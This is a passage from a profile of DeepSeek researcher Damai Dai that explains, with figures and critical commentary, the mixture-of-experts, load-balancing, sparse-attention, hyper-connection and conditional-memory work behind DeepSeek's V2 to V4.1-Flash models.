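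Dai and colleagues link the model's strength on quiz questions to his earlier work on knowledge neurons, because a mixture of experts puts most of its parameters in feed-forward networks. They attribute its weakness on multiple-choice questions to its having only 0.5 billion attention parameters, compared with 2.5 billion in DeepSeek 7B. The new model also beat Meta's LLaMA2 7B on most tests, but its training data contained more Chinese, mathematics and code, so that result is weaker evidence about the design.

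An early version with 145 billion parameters, trained on 245 billion tokens, also roughly matched the company's 67-billion-parameter ordinary model with 28.5 percent of the computation, but again did worse on MMLU.

### Tests with experts disabled

To test whether the experts had learned different things, Dai and colleagues blocked the highest-scoring experts for each token and made the router choose from the rest. DeepSeekMoE and the enlarged GShard model started at the same loss, but DeepSeekMoE's loss rose faster. This suggests that its experts were harder to replace and duplicated less of each other's knowledge.

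They also disabled the shared expert and ran one more of the others in its place. The loss rose from 1.808 to 2.414, which corresponds to a rise in perplexity from about 6 to about 11. This is limited evidence that a model needs a shared expert, because the other experts had trained alongside one that was always active and so didn't need to store the same knowledge. A model trained without a shared expert could have spread that knowledge across all its experts.

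Dai and colleagues tested the shared expert directly by training models that had full-size experts, with and without a shared one. The shared expert improved most scores. But all the models with smaller experts in that set of tests had a shared expert, so the tests don't show how much it adds to the complete design. The number of shared experts hardly affected the loss, which was 1.808 with one, 1.806 with two and 1.811 with four.

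The evidence for splitting experts is stronger. Splitting each expert in two improved performance, and splitting each in four improved it further. A model trained from scratch with half of GShard's active expert parameters still outperformed GShard.

### Balancing the load with a bias

More experts make load balancing harder. If a router sends most tokens to a few experts, the others barely train. Large models also spread their experts over many chips, so the chips with idle experts have to wait for the busiest chip.

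The usual remedy, which "DeepSeekMoE" also used, is an auxiliary loss, an extra penalty in the training objective:

α Σ fᵢPᵢ

Here fᵢ is the share of tokens that expert i receives, scaled so that the average is 1. Pᵢ is the expert's average score, and α sets the strength of the penalty. Training reduces the penalty by lowering the scores of busy experts. But the penalty also changes the model for a reason unrelated to predicting text, so a strong penalty makes the model worse, while a weak one leaves the load uneven.

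In August 2024, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts*, proposed a simpler method. Lean Wang did the work as a DeepSeek intern, and Dai is the last author. Each expert has a bias bᵢ, which starts at zero. The router chooses the experts with the highest sᵢ + bᵢ, but the weight on a chosen expert's output is still sᵢ alone. After every batch of training text, a fixed rule adjusts the bias:

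bᵢ ← bᵢ + 0.001 × sign(average load − load of expert i)

After each batch, the bias of an overloaded expert falls by 0.001 and that of an underused expert rises by 0.001. In a hypothetical example, the router chooses one expert per token, and a token scores 0.60 for expert A and 0.58 for expert B. If both biases start at zero, and A stays overloaded and B underused for 11 batches, the scores plus biases become 0.589 for A and 0.591 for B, and the token goes to B. B's output is still weighted by its original score of 0.58.

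The rule uses the load from previous text because a language model must not have information about the tokens it is about to predict. Expert Choice, a method in which each expert selects the tokens it processes, violates this. Wang and colleagues calculated that in a nine-layer model with 16 experts, the method could leak 50 bits per token, enough to identify the next token.

They tested the bias on models with 1 and 3 billion parameters. In the smaller model with an auxiliary loss, the busiest expert in a layer received on average 72 percent more tokens than it would under an even split. With the bias, the excess was 4 percent. Perplexity improved only slightly, from 9.56 to 9.50 in the smaller model and from 7.97 to 7.92 in the larger one.

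### DeepSeek-V2 and DeepSeek-V3

DeepSeek used the DeepSeekMoE design in V2, released in May 2024, and in V3, released that December. V3 also uses the bias method, as described in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (DeepSeek, 2024). All but the first three of V3's 61 layers use a mixture of experts. Each of these layers has one shared expert and 256 others, of which the router chooses 8. As the models grew, the share of parameters active for each token fell.

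| Model | Date | Total parameters | Activated parameters | Share activated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekMoE 16B | January 2024 | 16.4 billion | 2.8 billion | 17% |
| DeepSeekMoE 145B (early version) | January 2024 | 144.6 billion | 22.2 billion | 15% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | May 2024 | 236 billion | 21 billion | 9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 6% |

In DeepSeek's tests, V3's base model beat Meta's Llama 3.1 on most benchmarks, although Llama used all of its 405 billion parameters for every token. DeepSeek put the cost of training V3 at $5.576 million, assuming each chip rented for $2 per hour and leaving out earlier research and experiments. The expert design, less precise arithmetic and better communication between chips all helped keep the cost low. Dai is one of well over a hundred researchers and engineers on the report, which again lists them alphabetically.

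The report also describes a larger-scale test of the bias method, in a model with 228.7 billion parameters. Replacing the auxiliary loss with the bias improved most results. The score on a set of short programming problems rose from 40.2 to 46.3 percent, though the MMLU score fell from 68.3 to 67.2.

A further experiment casts doubt on the original explanation for these gains. The usual auxiliary loss balances the experts within each passage of text, whereas the bias balances them only over a whole batch. DeepSeek therefore tried an auxiliary loss that balanced them over the batch too. In models with 1 billion parameters, validation loss was 2.258 with the usual auxiliary loss and 2.253 with either the bias or the batch-wide auxiliary loss. In models with 3 billion parameters, the figures were 2.085 and 2.080.

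So the gain seems to come from the looser requirement rather than from removing the penalty. The usual requirement makes a passage of computer code use all the experts about equally. When the balance only has to hold over a whole batch, some experts can take most of the code as long as others take most of the prose. *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training* (2026) still presents the bias mainly as a way to avoid interference from the penalty, which now looks incomplete. V3 also kept a very weak penalty within each passage to prevent extreme imbalance.

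### Do shared experts help, and do experts specialise?

*Towards a Statistical Understanding of Mixture-of-Experts* (He, Yang and colleagues, September 2026) gave a theoretical argument for shared experts. If a problem has a common part and parts that vary with the kind of input, a shared expert can learn the common part once, leaving less for the other experts to learn. This supports Dai's reasoning, but the analysis avoids the full problem of training the router and experts together, so it shows how shared experts could help but not how much they help in a real language model. DeepSeek reduced the proportion of shared experts over time, from one for every three that the router chose in the 16-billion-parameter model to one for every eight in V3.

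Whether experts specialise depends partly on how specialisation is defined. "DeepSeekMoE" aimed to give each expert focused knowledge that did not overlap with the others'. Some later researchers found that experts favour certain subjects, while others found that routing mostly follows the token itself, much as in StableMoE's lists of adjectives and conjunctions.

In November 2026, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues tried to reconcile these findings in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* by studying the neurons inside the experts. They gave six models text from areas such as mathematics, medicine and code. They scored each neuron by its activation, the router's weight on its expert, and the size of the vector the neuron adds to the output. For each area, they then selected the top-scoring 6.25 percent of neurons in each layer.

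Two samples from the same area shared 58 to 74 percent of their top neurons, depending on the model. Samples from different areas shared 15 to 24 percent, and chance alone would give about 6 percent. On average, 13 to 23 percent of the experts held 66 to 83 percent of the neurons that were important only for a given area. Those experts received a larger share of the tokens from their own area than of the tokens from other areas, by 4 to 26 percentage points.

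A single expert could still hold neurons for several areas. Zhou and colleagues conclude that specialisation is real but doesn't follow the boundaries between experts. That counts against the strongest version of Dai's goal, in which each expert has separate knowledge, but it fits a weaker version in which experts have preferences. None of the six models was DeepSeek's, so the result applies to DeepSeek's design only indirectly. The V3 report has more direct evidence from two 16-billion-parameter models. Different kinds of text went to more clearly different experts in the model that used the bias than in the one with the usual penalty.

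## Work at DeepSeek since 2025 and his public statements

Since 2025 Dai has co-written three DeepSeek papers on Transformer design, covering attention, the connections between layers, and a memory that handles part of what the model's experts would otherwise do. He is not the first author of any of them. The author lists are not alphabetical, so his position in them is some indication of his contribution.

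### Reading only part of a long text

Dai is third of the 15 authors on *Native Sparse Attention* (Yuan, Gao and colleagues, 2025). Ordinary attention compares every token with all earlier ones, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the work. Yuan, Gao and colleagues estimate that attention takes 70 to 80 percent of the time a model needs to write a new token after 64,000 earlier ones.

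Their design is a form of sparse attention, which reads only a selected part of the preceding text. It has three branches:

- A compression branch gives a rough view of the whole text. A small network condenses each stretch of 32 tokens into one key and one value, with a new stretch starting every 16 tokens.
- A selection branch reads a few passages in full. It uses the match scores from the compressed keys to choose 16 blocks of 64 tokens, which always include the opening block and the two most recent.
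- A window branch reads the latest 512 tokens.

Each branch computes attention separately, and the layer adds the three results with weights between 0 and 1 that depend on the current token.

For a text of 65,536 tokens, the model reads about 4,096 compressed tokens, 1,024 selected ones and 512 recent ones, or 5,632 in total. Dividing 65,536 by 5,632 gives 11.6, which is the paper's figure for how much faster attention becomes when the model writes new tokens. Yuan and colleagues calculated this from the amount of data the chip has to read, rather than timing it. They timed attention only during training, where it was 9.0 times as fast when computing outputs and 6.0 times as fast when computing gradients.

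All these figures are for attention alone. If attention takes 75 percent of the time, making it 11.6 times as fast makes the whole model only about 3.2 times as fast.

To test quality, they trained two models with 27 billion parameters on 270 billion tokens, one with sparse attention and one with full attention. The sparse model averaged 0.456 on nine general tests, compared with 0.443 for the full-attention model. Those tests mostly use short texts, where sparse attention leaves out little, so the scores mainly show that the design doesn't reduce quality. On a collection of long-text tasks, the sparse model scored 0.469 and the full-attention model scored 0.437.

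The best rival sparse method scored 0.423 on the long texts, even though it calculated every match score before keeping the highest ones. Yuan and colleagues applied the rival methods to a model trained with full attention, but trained their own model with sparse attention from the start. The comparison supports their argument for training that way.

They also trained both models on worked solutions from DeepSeek-R1, the company's reasoning model, and tested them on AIME, an American mathematics competition. With a limit of 8,192 tokens per answer, the sparse model got 12.1 percent right and the other model got 4.6 percent. The test had 30 questions, so the difference is only about two more right answers.

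### Keeping signals stable between layers

Each step in a Transformer adds its result to the token's vector instead of replacing it:

new x = x + F(x)

Here F is an attention step or a feed-forward network. This is called a residual connection, and it lets information pass through many layers unchanged. In 2024 other researchers proposed hyper-connections, which replace the single vector with several parallel ones, called streams:

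new X = BX + C F(AX)

X contains all the streams. A combines them into one input for the layer, C distributes the layer's output among them, and B mixes them with each other. B is the main danger because its effect compounds from layer to layer. If B amplified a signal by 14 percent at each of 60 steps, the signal would grow to about 2,600 times its original size.

This happens in practice. In *mHC*, Xie, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained a 27-billion-parameter model with four streams and measured amplification of up to about 3,000 times. The model's error also jumped unexpectedly after about 12,000 training steps.

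They solve this by allowing no negative numbers in B and making every row and column add up to 1. For example, suppose two streams hold the values 10 and 2, and B has the rows (0.7, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.7). The new values are 7.6 and 4.4, so the streams have exchanged information but their total is still 12. Multiplying two matrices of this kind gives another of the same kind, so the guarantee holds for any number of layers.

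The program produces such a matrix by making all the entries positive and then rescaling the columns and rows in turn, 20 times. The result is only approximate, but the largest amplification fell to about 1.6.

The constraint matters mainly for stability, since most of the gain in test scores came from adding hyper-connections. On BBH, a set of reasoning tasks, the ordinary model scored 43.8, the one with unconstrained hyper-connections 48.9, and the constrained one 51.0. On MMLU the scores were 59.0, 63.0 and 63.4, in the same order. The constrained version took 6.7 percent longer to train than an ordinary model.

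Dai is the seventh of 20 authors, and the paper lists only the first three as core contributors, so it is weak evidence about his own ideas.

### A memory for short sequences of tokens

The third paper is closer to the subject of Dai's early research. In *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue that Transformers waste computation recognising familiar phrases. They borrow an example from earlier research, in which a model processes "Diana, Princess of Wales". In the first layers, the vector for "Wales" represents the country. By the fourth layer it represents a royal title, and it doesn't represent Diana until the sixth. A lookup table could supply that information in one step.

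The paper's 2026 ACL version lists Dai third of 14 authors, according to the ACL Anthology page *Damai Dai*, and calls the module Deep Sparse Embedding. A longer version calls the module Engram and lists him fourth of 21, because it adds Rui Tian second, as an equal contributor with Xin Cheng.

For the lookup, the program first merges tokens that differ only in details such as capital letters, which shrinks a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens by 23 percent. At each position, it then takes the last two tokens and the last three, such as "of Wales" and "Princess of Wales".

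Nearly a quadrillion three-token sequences are possible, so the table cannot have a row for each. Instead, a hash function, a fixed arithmetic rule, turns each sequence into a row number. Unrelated sequences sometimes get the same row, so the program uses eight hash functions for each sequence length, each with its own table. Two sequences that share a row in one table will rarely share a row in all eight. The program then joins the 16 vectors it finds into a single vector e.

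The same words can mean different things, so the model also has to decide whether the stored vector fits the context. It computes a key k and a value v from e and compares the key with the token's current vector h:

α = σ(h · k / √d)

new h = h + αv

The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, d is the length of h, and the model first scales h and k to a standard size. If the memory doesn't fit, α is close to 0 and the model mostly ignores it. In the examples that Cheng and colleagues show, α was high at the end of phrases such as "Alexander the Great" and "By the way". (The formula leaves out a small step that mixes neighbouring positions.)

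### Dividing parameters between experts and memory

A mixture of experts and a lookup table both let a model hold many parameters that it doesn't use for a given token. Cheng and colleagues asked how best to divide these inactive parameters between the two. They kept the total parameter count and the computation per token fixed, and replaced some experts with rows in the lookup table.

Validation loss followed a U-shaped curve as inactive parameters were moved from experts to memory. In models with 9.9 billion parameters, it fell from 1.7248 with experts alone to 1.7109 with about 80 percent of the inactive parameters in experts. With more memory than that, the loss rose because too few experts remained. A model with only 40 percent in experts did about as well as one with experts alone.

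The best share was between 75 and 80 percent in both model sizes they tested, 5.7 and 9.9 billion parameters. They call this a scaling law, which is a strong term for a result from two sizes that both had about ten times as many total parameters as activated ones.

They then trained three larger models on 262 billion tokens each, all using 3.8 billion parameters per token. The first had 72 experts besides its shared ones. The second had 55 and used the freed parameters for a memory, so both had 26.7 billion parameters in total. The third also had 55 but had a larger memory.

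| Test | Experts only | 5.7 billion parameters of memory | 18.5 billion parameters of memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 57.4 | 60.4 | 60.6 |
| BBH (reasoning) | 50.9 | 55.9 | 57.5 |
| TriviaQA (quiz questions) | 48.8 | 50.7 | 51.8 |
| PopQA (facts about named things) | 19.2 | 19.4 | 21.2 |
| MATH (mathematics problems) | 28.3 | 30.7 | 30.6 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 37.8 | 40.8 | 38.4 |

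The gains are broad. The smaller memory added five points on reasoning but almost nothing on PopQA, a test of factual knowledge, where one would expect a memory to help. The larger one helped with facts but lost most of the gain in programming. Cheng and colleagues attribute that loss to too little training.

The memory also helped with long texts, raising the score from 84.2 to 97.0 on a test of finding several hidden items in 32,000 tokens. To check that the model wasn't simply better overall, the researchers repeated the test with a version of it whose training they had stopped early, when its loss matched that of the model without memory. That version also scored 97.0. They attribute the gain to attention no longer having to piece together common phrases, which lets it concentrate on distant text.

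The table slows the model only slightly. Its row numbers depend only on the text, so a computer can fetch the rows from ordinary memory before the layer needs them. But a router chooses experts using vectors that the model has yet to compute. When Cheng and colleagues attached a table of 100 billion parameters to a model with 8 billion, the model produced text 2.8 percent more slowly.

### Effects on the early layers

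Cheng and colleagues propose that a phrase table improves reasoning because it handles what the early layers would otherwise do, leaving more layers for harder problems. They tested this explanation in several ways.

They converted the vectors from the model's intermediate layers into predictions and compared these with its final prediction. With the memory, the early layers' predictions were closer to the final one than without it. They also compared the vectors in the two models' layers and found that layer 5 of the model with memory was most similar to about layer 12 of the model without it. They conclude that the memory in effect makes the model deeper.

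That conclusion goes somewhat further than the evidence. The layer comparison used only the last tokens of named entities, such as "Wales" in Diana's title, where a phrase table should help most. The comparison doesn't show that the model is seven layers ahead on an ordinary word, or that it uses the spare layers for reasoning.

The best position for the memory supports their account. In a smaller model with 12 layers, a single memory worked best at the second layer and was less useful in higher layers. One layer of attention apparently provided enough context to judge whether a stored vector fitted.

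In another test, they switched off the memory in the finished model, and its TriviaQA score fell to 29 percent of its previous level, while its score on a reading test fell only to 93 percent. They infer that the memory is the main store of the model's factual knowledge. But a model trained with a memory from the start does not need to store the same facts elsewhere, and disabling the shared expert in DeepSeekMoE had the same problem. The model trained without a memory scored almost as well on TriviaQA as the one with its memory on, so experts can hold most of those facts too.

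### The connection with knowledge neurons

The paper on conditional memory gives some support for seeing it as a continuation of Dai's work on stored facts. Its review of related research cites "Knowledge Neurons", among several other works, as evidence that feed-forward networks act as memories of keys and values. However, the paper traces the design itself to older methods that use short sequences of words, and it does not cite Neural Knowledge Bank, Dai's earlier addition of memory to a Transformer.

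Neural Knowledge Bank compared each token with all of its keys, so a larger memory would have needed more computation, whereas conditional memory looks up a few rows directly, however large the table is. But editing a single stored vector, as Dai did in Neural Knowledge Bank, would be riskier in a hashed table, because unrelated phrases share rows.

Dai also continued to publish with Sui's group on how models work internally. In a 2025 paper with Fangwei Zhu and Sui, listed on *Damai Dai*, he helped show that simple linear formulas can recover the numbers in an addition problem from a model's internal vectors, and that adding a vector can change the model's answer. He and the group published another paper in 2025 on parameter activation.

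### What DeepSeek-V4 and V4.1-Flash use

DeepSeek described its next main models in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). The larger one, V4-Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters and activates 49 billion, or about 3 percent, which is about half the share in V3. V4 keeps the DeepSeekMoE design, including shared experts and the bias method for load balancing. It adds the constrained hyper-connections from "mHC" but not conditional memory.

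V4 changes how tokens are routed to experts. V3 scored the match between a token and an expert with the sigmoid function σ, which never exceeds 1. V4 uses √(ln(1 + eˣ)), which has no upper limit, so strong preferences remain distinct. Matches of 4 and 9 would score 0.98 and 1.00 in V3, but 2.0 and 3.0 in V4. V4 also removes a limit on how many groups of chips a token's experts could be spread over.

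Third, V4 replaces the ordinary feed-forward networks in V3's first few layers with experts. A fixed hash function assigns tokens to these experts, as in Hash Layer, one of the designs Dai compared with StableMoE in 2022.

V4's attention resembles "Native Sparse Attention", but the connection is less certain. One of V4's two kinds of attention condenses the earlier text, selects some of the condensed entries, and adds a window of recent tokens. The 2025 design instead used the full text of the blocks it selected. The V4 report does not cite "Native Sparse Attention", so it doesn't establish that one design came from the other.

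DeepSeek added conditional memory to a main model in September 2026. According to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), that model has 552 billion parameters in its main network and 196 billion in memory. The memory is 26 percent of the total, close to the 20 to 25 percent that worked best in the small experiments. The model also looks up sequences of four tokens, which Cheng and colleagues had found slightly unhelpful in a small memory but suggested might help in a larger one.

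V4.1-Flash also revises the constrained hyper-connections. Each layer combines the streams using weights that the previous layer calculated, so the chip doesn't have to read the streams twice. For load balancing, the model keeps separate biases for text and image tokens, because the two may favour different experts. DeepSeek reports that V4.1-Flash outperforms V4-Flash overall, but the new model is also much larger and has different attention and training data, so the improvement is weak evidence of the memory's effect.

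### Present position and public statements

Dai was still at DeepSeek in September 2026. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, the most recent evidence found, marks people who have left with an asterisk and lists him under "Research & Engineering" without one. His account on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, also shows him as a member of the DeepSeek organisation.

His exact job is unclear. Tech Buzz China says he is known for "infrastructure and inference optimization", meaning the systems that run finished models, but its profile of him is unreliable and no better source supports the description. The directory LLMpeople, in a profile last reviewed in June 2026, calls him a researcher at DeepSeek and lists no specific role. His papers cover speed and hardware closely, but they are mainly about model design, and none of them shows that he leads an infrastructure team.

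Limited web searches in Chinese and English found no talk, interview or post by Dai on any subject, including AI safety, alignment and governance. He may have made public statements that the searches missed.

Dai's colleague Deli Chen said at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen that AI could take over most human work within ten to twenty years and that technology companies would have to act as "defenders", according to TMTPOST's *DeepSeek Researcher Warns of AI's Long-Term Risks at World Internet Conference*. Chen and Dai have written several papers together, but that does not mean Dai shares these views.
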